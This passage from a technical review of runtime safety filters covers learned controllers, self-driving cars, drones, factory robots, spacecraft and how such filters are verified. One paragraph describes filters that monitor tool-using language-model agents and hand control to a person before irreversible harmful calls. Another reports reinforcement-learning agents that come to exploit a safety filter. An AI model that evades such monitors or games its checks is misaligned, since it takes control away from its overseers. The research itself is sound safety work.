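The penalty was less effective with a filter that simulated its recovery. In two-dimensional docking, removing that filter cut the success rate from 92 to 34 percent for agents trained without a penalty, and from 73 to 46 percent for agents trained with one. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with and without the filter. On the pendulum, PPO agents whose training data contained the filter's corrections lasted all 200 steps with the filter but averaged 65 without it.

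Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that this is partly due to chance, since agents trained the same way from different random seeds can differ. They found that the most reliable training method overall was to leave out the filter and penalise violations. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions. Switching filters produced better agents than correcting filters, probably because switching filters intervene later and leave the agent more to explore.

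These results come from three simulated tasks. The designers of the docking tasks chose the rewards with PPO in mind, and agents trained with the other algorithm, SAC, rarely docked. The comparison between algorithms is therefore weaker than the evidence that dependence can occur.

The later paper *Learning When to Act* (2026) found an advantage in training with the filter. Its agent chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a quadrotor, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a cart balancing a pole. Both also strayed further from their targets. The paper explains that the filter guides training and then provides a safety floor that the finished policy can exploit.

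Relying on the filter in this way is reasonable if the filter will always be present, but it makes the filter's failures more important. Suppose a filter fails in one of every 1,000 interventions. It would fail about once in a million hours if the controller needs it once in 1,000 hours, but about once in 1,000 hours if an agent needs it every hour. This is a practical reason to want some confidence in the primary controller, as Hobbs and colleagues advise.

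### Learned value functions

The Hamilton-Jacobi value function V gives the best margin that a controller can guarantee, but a grid can store it for only about six state variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network. Training picks random states and times, evaluates the right-hand side of the differential equation for V given earlier, and adjusts the network to bring the result closer to zero. Training also makes V match h at the final time. The equation provides the training signal, so nobody has to supply correct values of V.

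This helps with groups of vehicles. Earlier methods computed an unsafe set for each pair and combined the sets, which can miss cases where avoiding one aircraft leads into the path of another. DeepReach treats all the vehicles as one system. But *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) reported no known method for accurately verifying the resulting sets in high dimensions. The later approximations mentioned above, with up to 80 dimensions, still come with no guarantee.

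Reinforcement learning can approximate V even when the dynamics are available only as a simulator. The usual training rule, without disturbances, is

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ min{ h(x), max over u of V(F(x, u)) }

where the discount γ is slightly less than 1. The discount ensures that repeated updates converge to a single answer, but it also gives less weight to later violations. Take the earlier car two units from the wall at a speed of 2.5, which cannot avoid a crash. In steps of half a time unit, γ = 0.9 gives V = −0.50, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. With γ = 0.5, V is 1.11 and the doomed car appears safe. The discount alone can cause this mistake, even if the network fits the rule perfectly.

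### Learned barrier functions and their errors

A network can also represent a control barrier function. Training uses examples of safe and unsafe states, and penalises the network when it gives an example the wrong sign or when no permitted command satisfies the barrier condition at a state. Hsu and colleagues describe a related method that learns from expert demonstrations and then uses smoothness to verify the result.

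The smoothness argument extends finitely many tests to all the states between them. Let q(x) be the amount by which the best permitted command satisfies the barrier condition at state x. Suppose q changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within r of a tested one. If q is at least Lr at every tested state, it cannot be negative anywhere. With L = 4 and r = 0.05, q must be at least 0.2 at every tested state. This proves that a permitted command satisfies the condition at every state of the model, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of points in a grid does.

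Random sampling avoids that growth but gives a probability instead of a proof. As with the conformal guarantees described earlier, the probability applies only if the machine operates under the same conditions as in the tests.

If a learned value function is proven never to be wrong by more than ε, a predicted value of at least ε shows that some controller can keep the machine safe. The learned backup controller may still choose the wrong commands, so engineers have to check it separately.

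### Unsafe sets learned from images

Some hazards have no obvious formula. A robot lifting an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but its cameras cannot see where every sweet is, and nobody has a simple equation for how the bag moves. But people can easily recognise a spill in a picture, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter from such judgements in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*.

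The filter uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. The model converts camera images into a list of numbers z, called the *latent state*, and predicts how z will change. A second network, ℓ(z), takes the place of the constraint function h. The researchers trained it on labelled images, with the penalties

max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} for an image without a failure
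max{0, δ + ℓ(z)} for an image with a failure

where δ is a small positive number. The penalties push ℓ above δ for safe images and below −δ for failures. The unsafe set then consists of the latent states where ℓ(z) < 0. Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces a value function and a backup policy, so the robot does not have to spill more sweets to learn how to avoid it.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, because they could compute the exact answer on a grid. The filter used images and the car's heading as input. Its backup policy kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states where safety was possible. A similar learned policy that was given the car's exact position succeeded for 246.

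In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a collision filter would have been too strict. In one unsafe run, the blocks finished falling at step 28, but the value function identified the fall as unavoidable at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36 to 20 percent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 percent.

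#### The bag of Skittles

For the physical test, a Franka robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,000 sequences of random actions, 150 lifts without a spill, and 150 lifts with one. The researchers labelled the failures by hand. The filter checked commands 15 times a second and took over when the predicted value fell to 0.3 or less.

The same filter acted on commands from a person operating the arm remotely and from two learned policies. When the operator pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply, the filter stopped the motion. It slowed the operator's side-to-side movements and did not interfere when the operator held the bag by its open end.

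One policy had learned a bad grip from demonstrations with a sealed bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle, whereas the robot often lost most of the bag without the filter. The other policy had learned a good grip and spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The improvement for the first policy is large, but its size is uncertain because four spills in 15 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 8 to 55 percent.

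The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, although it began to intervene before the Classic bag spilled. The M&M's bags were stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model recognised a similar object but predicted its motion wrongly.

Their filter also needs a new value function for every new constraint. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter that takes the constraint as a written instruction and adapts to it during operation. This avoids retraining, but the filter must also learn to map the instruction to an unsafe set, and that mapping can be wrong.

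### Does a learned filter defeat the purpose?

Runtime assurance is meant to let engineers verify something simpler than a complicated controller. A learned filter seems to make the safety argument depend on an unverified network again, and researchers in the field largely accept this. Hsu and colleagues state that filters that rely on neural networks to judge safety come with no guarantees, and Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

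Hsu and colleagues describe a filter in which a learned policy serves as the backup controller. Before passing each command, a conventional monitor computes the reachable set under that policy. If the reachable set touches the unsafe set or does not end in the backup set, the filter rejects the command and continues a recovery that it has already checked. A poor learned policy therefore makes the filter more cautious but not less safe. This solution works where engineers have a trustworthy model and a written constraint, but they have neither for a bag of sweets.

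For such hazards, the realistic alternative may be no filter. A learned filter that prevents most spills is useful even without a proof, but engineers should treat it as a way to reduce risk, not as a guarantee. They can still use a conventional filter to keep the arm away from people, and give that filter priority when the two filters conflict.

A learned filter can also stay the same while the controllers change, so engineers can build up evidence about one component. That evidence transfers only partly, because a new controller may take the machine into states that earlier tests never reached. If the controller and the filter learned from the same images, an unfamiliar object may also cause errors in both at once, so the filter would be most likely to fail when it is needed.

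### Language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same control theory to agents built on language models, which pursue a goal by calling software tools or giving commands in text. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes the state by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it is in a protected directory. The dynamics are the probabilities that each tool call changes those facts, estimated from logs with an allowance for error, and the unsafe set contains the states after an irreversible harmful call. The backup is to stop and hand over to a person. In a simulated file system, seven controllers caused no harm in 1,050 episodes with the filter. Without it, the worst controller caused harm in 84.7 percent of its episodes. The guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture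 everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next, and testing this assumption against logs can show that it is false but cannot prove it true. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model's internal representation of the text as the state, learns the consequences of actions in a simulator, and defines the unsafe set by outcomes such as a collision or an overspent budget. Stopping is not always safe for a moving car, so the filter learns a recovery policy. This policy brought a simulated car safely to its goal in 77 percent of runs, compared with 85 percent for a version that was given the car's true position. When a language model commands a physical machine, the original definitions still apply, and *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes an ordinary barrier function filter between the model and the actuators.

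## Road vehicles, drones, industrial robots and spacecraft

Every recovery has to end in a safe state. A car or a robot arm can usually stop, and many drones can hover until their batteries run low, but a spacecraft needs a suitable orbit. These differences affect how early a filter must act and how much harm an unnecessary intervention can do.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

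For road vehicles, the unsafe set contains every state in which two vehicles touch. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for how self-driving cars should behave around other road users. One rule sets the minimum distance a car must keep from the car ahead.

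The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates until then. It stops without a collision if the gap is at least

d_min = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response, b_r is the weakest braking it will then apply, and b_f is the hardest braking the front car is capable of. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

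Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles an hour). The response time is 1 second, the acceleration is up to 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The rear car covers 21.5 metres while responding and reaches 23 metres per second, then needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore

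21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the rule assumes that the rear car brakes no harder than the front car can, so once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, the cars could touch while both were still moving, and the formula could give too small a gap.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car at or beyond the safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. A closer car must carry out a prescribed evasion called the *proper response*. This makes the rule a switching filter with the safe set d − d_min ≥ 0 and braking as its backup. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the hardest comfortable braking as the proper response, so a car following the rule may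 still be able to brake harder.

### What to assume about other drivers

A gap of 62.6 metres at this speed is just over three seconds of travel. The familiar two-second rule gives only 40 metres, and under the same assumptions a car following at that distance would hit the front car at about 13 metres per second. The minimum gap depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
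|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 45.0 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 43.2 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 29.6 m |
| Front car stops instantly, as in a crash | 87.6 m |

The 2017 paper argues that some assumptions about other drivers are unavoidable, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. Since no action is absolutely safe, RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas instead of trying to guarantee absolute safety. The paper also requires the rules to allow agile driving, because an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

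*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the aim as rules that guarantee, as a mathematical theorem, that vehicles avoid collisions. But the proof requires constraints on every vehicle involved, as the 2024 paper on safety architecture notes. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, a car following 62.6 metres behind will hit it at about 14 metres per second, even though its driver or software obeyed the rule.

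The dispute is about whether it is reasonable to plan for such a case. A gap of 87.6 metres would cover it, but in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into the space, and the car would have to keep slowing down to restore the gap. A shorter gap keeps traffic moving but allows some crashes in which the passengers would be hurt even though the following car would not be to blame.

Mathematics can't settle this choice, because it only shows which gap follows from which numbers. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on such models, lists the kinds of behaviour that developers must make assumptions about but doesn't set the values. Some values also have to change with road conditions. On ice, the rear car may be unable to brake at 4 m/s², in which case the 62.6-metre gap no longer guarantees that it can avoid hitting the car in front.

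### Automatic emergency braking

*Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) guards against the same collisions but acts much later. Many drivers follow more closely than the RSS distance, so a system that braked at 62.6 metres would intervene constantly. AEB brakes only when a crash is imminent, which reduces nuisance activations, but sometimes it only makes the crash less severe.

The best evidence on the effect of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the United States comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled, so they compared the number of relevant crashes with the number of control crashes,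 which the feature could not affect. For example, if cars without AEB hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with AEB did so 51 times for every 100, the estimated reduction would be 49 percent.

| Equipment | Crash type | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Striking the vehicle ahead | 49.1% fewer | 55.3% fewer | 41.8% fewer |
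| Pedestrian AEB | Striking a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% fewer | 7.9% fewer | 10.0% fewer |
| Lane warning, keeping and centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% fewer | 10.6% fewer | 12% fewer |

For pedestrian AEB, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because crashes with uninjured pedestrians often go unreported. The true effect of pedestrian AEB plausibly lies between 3.6 and 13.2 percent. The estimate for ordinary AEB is much more precise, and it rose from 45.5 percent for the 2015–2017 model years to 51.6 percent for 2021–2023.

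These figures are much stronger evidence than the Auto GCAS count of saves, because they compare vehicles with and without AEB and include its failures. They measure the effect of having AEB installed, since the records do not show whether it was switched on. Drivers who buy cars with AEB may also differ from those who don't, and the analysts could only partly correct for this. Carmakers helped lead the study, but the crash data came from the police, and the nonprofit MITRE analyzed it.

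PARTS's later study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which AEB may help less. Cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of the striking cars in crashes on curves, on wintry roads and with older drivers. The study did not measure effectiveness in those conditions, but AEB plausibly helps less on wintry roads because it brakes late, which leaves little room for a longer stopping distance.

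High speed causes a similar problem. In track tests for AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), three of four cars avoided a stationary target at 45 miles an hour. None of those three avoided it at 55, where the braking distance is about 50% longer.

#### The US rule in 2026

Nearly all new US cars and light trucks have automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the debate is about how well it must perform. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge covering vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

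NHTSA issued a binding standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) set out its requirements in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle and up to 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

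The carmakers' trade association asked for changes and, after winning only minor ones, sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that AEB still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the proposal.

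The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it endangered road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The AAA results support NHTSA's claim that some cars are not ready for 62 miles an hour, but they do not show that carmakers need until 2031. A later deadline also gives carmakers less reason to hurry.

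### Geofences for drones

A *geofence* is a boundary that a drone must not cross. The unsafe set contains every position outside a "stay-in" region or inside a "stay-out" region. Many commercial drones enforce their geofences in the autopilot, so a single software fault can both make the drone fly away and disable the geofence.

NASA responded by developing Safeguard, a device separate from the autopilot. *Safeguard*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes it as a Simplex architecture. The device uses nothing from the autopilot and has its own position sources, which can include ground transmitters in case GPS fails. It checks whether the drone is inside each region in two ways. The first method draws a line outward from the drone and counts the edges the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The second method counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone.

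#### Three boundaries

The fence itself is the *hard boundary*. Inside it, at a distance ε, lies the *terminate boundary*, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after losing power. Further inside lies a *warning boundary*, which gives the autopilot a chance to turn back first. (For a stay-out region, the order is reversed.)

Without air resistance or wind, a drone in level flight at speed v and height H lands at a distance

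ε = v√(2H/g)

from the point where its motors stop. From 30 metres, that is 4.9 metres at a speed of 2 metres per second and 14.8 metres at 6. Safeguard recalculates both inner boundaries as the speed changes, so a slow drone can fly closer to the fence than a fast one.

Safeguard sends a warning to the autopilot or to ICAROUS, NASA software that plans avoidance manoeuvres. ICAROUS can steer the drone around a forbidden region or send it back the way it came. If the drone still reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggers a separate mechanism that lands the drone, opens a parachute or cuts the motors.

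#### Flights at NASA Langley

In one test, an eight-rotor drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a forbidden road junction. Safeguard issued a warning and the drone bounced back. It approached twice more at lower speeds, getting closer each time before bouncing back again. In a second test, the researchers made the autopilot ignore the warning to simulate an autopilot failure. The drone flew on to the terminate boundary and landed before reaching the junction.

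In *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, Moore, Balachandran and colleagues report 123 research flights between June 2017 and March 2018, many of them with Safeguard and ICAROUS. In one of the last flights, ICAROUS steered the drone around a forbidden region, abandoned a waypoint that the researchers had placed outside the fence, and turned the drone away from a second one. The two drones were 20 metres apart in height, so they could not have collided. Neither team saw any false alarms or missed detections by Safeguard, but neither reports the number of boundary encounters, so their results don't give a failure rate.

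Most of these flights ended in a landing, because cutting power to the motors destroys the drone. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 further flights. Two of them ended when an explosive cutter severed the motors' power cable. One went as planned, and the drone fell into a net. In the other, the drone climbed unexpectedly when the operator switched to automatic flight, then began an emergency descent and drifted with the wind towards the fence. Safeguard cut the power while the safety pilot was trying to regain control, and the drone came down inside the boundary.

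That accident is better evidence than the staged tests because nobody had planned the fault. The falls also showed that the simple formula, which ignores wind and air resistance, underestimates how far a drone travels. With tailwinds of 8 and 6 knots, the drones travelled about 17 and 15 metres, while the formula predicts 11 and 12. Geuther and colleagues attribute the difference to wind, drag and lift from propellers that were still spinning. Safeguard adds an allowance for such effects, but the allowance set for the first drone was too small to cover the difference on its own.

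A later NASA framework (Ancel et al., 2024) covers geofences and also tracks the risk of losing navigation, the radio link or control of the aircraft. When a risk passes its threshold, the framework changes the autopilot's flight mode, either automatically or through the pilot.

### Robots that share space with people

Factories traditionally used fences to keep people away from robot arms. *Speed and separation monitoring* replaces the fence with sensors that track people and stop the robot before anyone can reach it. The unsafe set contains the states in which a person touches a moving robot, and the recovery action is to stop the robot. The method was previously in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and is now in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots.

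The robot must stop if a person comes closer than the *protective separation distance*

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_h + Z_r

- v_h(T_r + T_s) is how far the person walks while the robot reacts, in time T_r, and stops, in time T_s.
- v_r T_r is how far the robot moves towards the person before it starts to brake.
- B is the robot's braking distance.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
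- Z_h and Z_r are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the sensors do not measure walking speed, designers assume that the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. Take a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3. Let C be 0.2 metres, Z_h 0.1 and Z_r 0.01. Then

S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 1.20 metres

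More than half of this distance comes from the person's movement. Stopping the robot faster therefore reduces the distance in two ways: the robot travels less while braking, and the person has less time to approach.

The formula also gives a speed limit for each distance. With the same brakes, the robot may move at 2 metres per second when the nearest person is 2.23 metres away, but only at 0.25 metres per second when the person is 0.62 metres away. A robot that slows as someone approaches can therefore keep working at distances where a robot at full speed would have to stop.

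Like RSS, the method relies on an assumption about other people, in this case how fast they move. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres while the robot reacted and stopped, which is 0.56 metres more than the formula allows, and could reach the robot while it was still moving. Nobody appears to have published accident figures for this method comparable to the crash data for cars, so the evidence for it is mainly the calculation and measurements of each robot's stopping time.

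### Spacecraft that approach each other

In Hobbs and colleagues' rendezvous example, the unsafe set is a keep-out zone extending half a kilometre from the target. The spacecraft recovers by entering one of the safe drifting orbits described earlier.

Let x be the chaser's height above the target and y its distance ahead along the orbit. For a target in a circular orbit and a chaser nearby, the motion is approximately

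ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + u_x,  ÿ = −2nẋ + u_y

where u_x and u_y are the accelerations from the engine and n is the rate at which the target circles the Earth. A typical value in low orbit is n = 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. With the engine off, one solution is

x = b sin(nt),  y = 2b cos(nt)

This is an ellipse around the target, with a closest approach of b. The ellipses with b of at least 500 metres avoid the keep-out zone and together form the backup set. The chaser enters the backup set when ẏ = −2nx and y = 2ẋ/n, if the ellipse is large enough.

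For docking, the filter that Hamilton and colleagues used with their learning agents limited the chaser's speed to 0.2 + 0.00205d metres per second at a distance of d metres. The slope is 2n, so natural motion along the safe elliptical orbits never breaks the limit. The ratio of speed to distance on such an orbit is highest at the closest point, where the chaser is at distance b and moves at 2nb.

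Staying within the limit also requires little braking. A chaser flying straight in at the highest permitted speed needs to decelerate at only about 0.0008 m/s² when it is 100 metres away, not counting the thrust needed to counter the orbital forces.

Spacecraft have used similar protection in flight. The European Space Agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo ship, docked with the International Space Station five times between 2008 and 2014. A separate monitoring computer could override the main ones and move the ship away from the station. Controllers demonstrated this manoeuvre in space before the first docking.

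NASA's DART spacecraft shows how such protection can fail. In 2005, it bumped into the satellite it was supposed to approach. Its collision avoidance function used the same faulty navigation data as its guidance, so its estimates of distance and speed were wrong too. Safeguard's separate position sources are meant to prevent this kind of shared error.

### When stopping is safe

Stopping is safer for an industrial robot arm than for a road vehicle, drone or spacecraft, because people nearby can walk away. But an arm that stops while pressing someone against a bench keeps that person trapped, and a gripper that loses power may drop its load. Designers therefore have to provide a way to free a trapped person and use a gripper that holds its load without power.

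Whether it is safe for a car to brake suddenly depends on the traffic behind it. Suppose AEB mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s. A driver following 40 metres behind at the same speed, who takes one second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², hits the stopped car at about 6 m/s. Because of this risk, a car's filter can't brake at every doubtful signal, and NHTSA has asked for data on false braking along with comments on the new deadline.

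Cutting a drone's motors also stops it, which protects people outside the geofence but endangers anyone underneath. Safeguard terminates the flight if either of its GPS sources fails or if the two disagree too much. This makes sense over an empty field, where a drone can fall without hurting anyone, but would be dangerous over a crowd. Auto GCAS instead stays inactive when its navigation fails, which makes sense because a wrong manoeuvre in an F-16 could kill its pilot.

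Near another spacecraft, stopping to avoid the keep-out zone may cause a spacecraft to enter it. Suppose the chaser is 1 kilometre ahead of the target and 50 metres higher, and it cancels all its motion relative to the target. The higher orbit is slower, so the chaser begins to drift back. It enters the keep-out zone about 42 minutes later and eventually passes within 350 metres of the target. If it had been moving at about half a metre per second in the right direction, it would have stayed outside the zone on a safe ellipse.

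## Verifying the filter and certifying an aircraft that relies on it

A safety filter can make up for an unverified controller only if engineers verify the filter itself. Hobbs and colleagues put the problem as "who checks the checker?" A second filter could watch the first, but then somebody would have to verify the second. Engineers avoid this regress by making the filter simple enough for ordinary verification. They have to show five things:

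| What engineers must show | How it can go wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe set covers the hazards | A model with no stall speed let a filter stop a simulated aircraft in midair | Hazard analysis |
| The mathematics is right | A drone filter checked where a recovery ended but not whether it hit anything on the way | Theorem proving |
| The code matches the mathematics | A programmer reverses an inequality | Model checking, code analysis, tests |
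| The code runs in time | A check that averages 0.03 milliseconds sometimes takes 4.1 | Worst-case timing analysis |
| The inputs can be trusted | One faulty data unit made an airliner pitch down | Independent sensors, consistency checks |

Software tools help most with the mathematics and the code. They can check a design against its written requirements but cannot show that a requirement is missing. Hobbs and colleagues quote the researcher Kristin Rozier, who calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

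### Proving the mathematics

A filter makes decisions in steps while the machine moves continuously. Computer scientists call this combination a *hybrid system*. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from Carnegie Mellon University, checks proofs about such systems. Engineers describe the filter and the machine as a short program that includes differential equations, then state what must be true throughout every possible run.

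For the car approaching a wall, let x be its position, v its speed and T the longest time between decisions. The program repeats two steps:

1. Choose u = −1, or choose u = 1 if −2x − v² ≥ 4vT + 2T².
2. Let the car move with ẋ = v and v̇ = u for any time up to T, as long as v ≥ 0.

The theorem is that if −2x − v² ≥ 0 at the start, then x ≤ 0 at every later moment, however many times the program repeats.

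The number of possible runs is infinite, so the proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that every repetition preserves. Here it is h = −2x − v² ≥ 0. The engineer has to show that h ≥ 0 holds at the start, that it implies x ≤ 0, and that one repetition preserves it. Full braking leaves h unchanged. Accelerating for a time t lowers h by 4vt + 2t², and the test in step 1 allows for that loss. If the test omits the term 2T², the proof fails, because the program would let a car standing against the wall accelerate into it.

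With T = 0.1, this test triggers braking at 1.3 seconds, as the earlier switching filter did. But the theorem also covers every moment between decisions, which methods that work in steps leave unchecked. KeYmaera X uses a small core program to check each step of the proof, but relies on other software for some of the arithmetic. The ACAS X proofs use the same logic.

#### Monitors generated from the proof

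A theorem about the model does not apply to a car whose brakes are weaker than the model assumes. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, uses the verified model to generate conditions that a computer can check during operation. For the car, one condition checks that the decision u is either −1, or 1 with enough margin. This is the same test the filter uses, but engineers derive it from the model by a proved transformation instead of writing it by hand.

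Another condition compares each new measurement with the previous one. If the car had position x and speed v and received the command u, the new values x⁺ and v⁺ must satisfy

v⁺ = v + ut,  x⁺ = x + vt + ut²/2, for some t from 0 to T

The theorem applies to the real car as long as both conditions hold. If the brakes work at only 80 percent strength, a car that brakes from a speed of 1.3 for a tenth of a time unit slows to 1.22 instead of 1.2, and the second condition fails.

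The warning may come too late. That car was 0.905 units from the wall when it began to brake, but with weak brakes it needs 1.06 units to stop. Engineers therefore still have to include a range of braking strengths in the model. The equations then become ranges too, which would be necessary anyway because noisy measurements never match an exact equation.

### Checking the switching logic

The part of a filter that decides who is in control usually has few states, and a *model checker* can examine all of them. Suppose a latched filter has three modes (primary, backup and off) and four yes-or-no signals: recovery needed, release timer expired, sensors healthy, and pilot override. That makes 3 × 2⁴ = 48 combinations. One requirement, in words, is:

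*Always, if a recovery is needed, the sensors are healthy and the pilot has not overridden the filter, the backup is in control at the next step.*

Suppose the code checks the release timer first and returns control whenever it has expired. The model checker finds a case in which the timer expires while the aircraft still needs the recovery, and prints the sequence of events that leads to it. Testers could easily miss this case because the two conditions have to coincide. The reversed activation conditions in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues would fail such a check immediately. The tutorial cites work that applies formal verification to a Simplex filter for spacecraft attitude and to the switching logic for automatic spacecraft manoeuvres.

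The number of combinations doubles with every added signal, and 40 signals give about a trillion. The model checker also doesn't check how "recovery needed" is computed, so engineers have to prove separately that the monitor computes it correctly. They can check the code with *static analysis*, which looks for errors such as division by zero without running the program. Computers round their results while the proofs use exact numbers, so the filter needs a small margin for rounding.

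### A chain of contracts

Different teams often build the sensor, the monitor and the backup controller. Contracts like those that Schierman proposed for the layers of aircraft control, known as *assume-guarantee contracts*, let each team verify its own component. Somebody then checks that each assumption follows from another component's guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the idea with an automatic collision avoidance system. Here is a chain with invented numbers for a drone that must stop before it reaches a building:

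| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Position sensor | Satellite signals are available | An error of at most 2 m, in data at most 0.1 s old |
| Monitor | The sensor's guarantee | An order to stop within 0.1 s of a measured distance of 58 m or less |
| Switch | An order from the monitor | The backup takes control within 0.1 s |
| Backup controller | A speed of at most 20 m/s and limited wind | The drone stops within 50 m |

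When the drone is 56 metres from the building, the measured distance is at most 58 metres, so the monitor triggers a stop. The three delays add up to 0.3 seconds, during which the drone travels at most 6 metres. The backup therefore takes control at least 50 metres from the building and stops the drone in time.

Writing the chain down also shows which guarantees are missing. No component guarantees that the aircraft will stay within the speed limit of 20 metres per second. The primary controller can't guarantee this because nobody has verified it. The designers need either a trusted speed limiter or a monitor that calculates the threshold from the measured speed. Nothing guarantees the satellite signals either, so the monitor needs a rule for what to do when it loses them.

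If a supplier later delivers a switch that takes 0.5 seconds, the drone travels another 8 metres and the chain no longer proves the result. The designers can repair the chain by raising the threshold to 66 metres, without retesting the sensor or the backup controller.

### The reliability arithmetic

A certification authority also wants to know how often the whole system will fail. Suppose the primary controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 flight hours, and the filter fails to correct one such command in 100,000. The rate of accidents is then

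10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

which is the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. Demonstrating that rate directly, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without an accident. Demonstrating the two factors separately takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous command and 300,000 recoveries without a failure. That is still far more than the 1,670 recoveries in the final test programme for the F-16's ground collision system, but engineers can run most of them in simulation if they can show that the simulator is accurate.

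#### Faults that defeat both

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. In general, the second factor has to be the probability that the filter fails *given that* the primary controller has just issued a dangerous command. Suppose a sensor fault that occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour both misleads the primary controller and hides the danger from the filter. The total becomes

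10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or about 100 times the limit. Improving either controller hardly helps:

| Change | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Filter ten times as reliable | 1.001 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Primary controller ten times as reliable, apart from the shared fault | 1.001 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Independent check that catches 99% of shared faults | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
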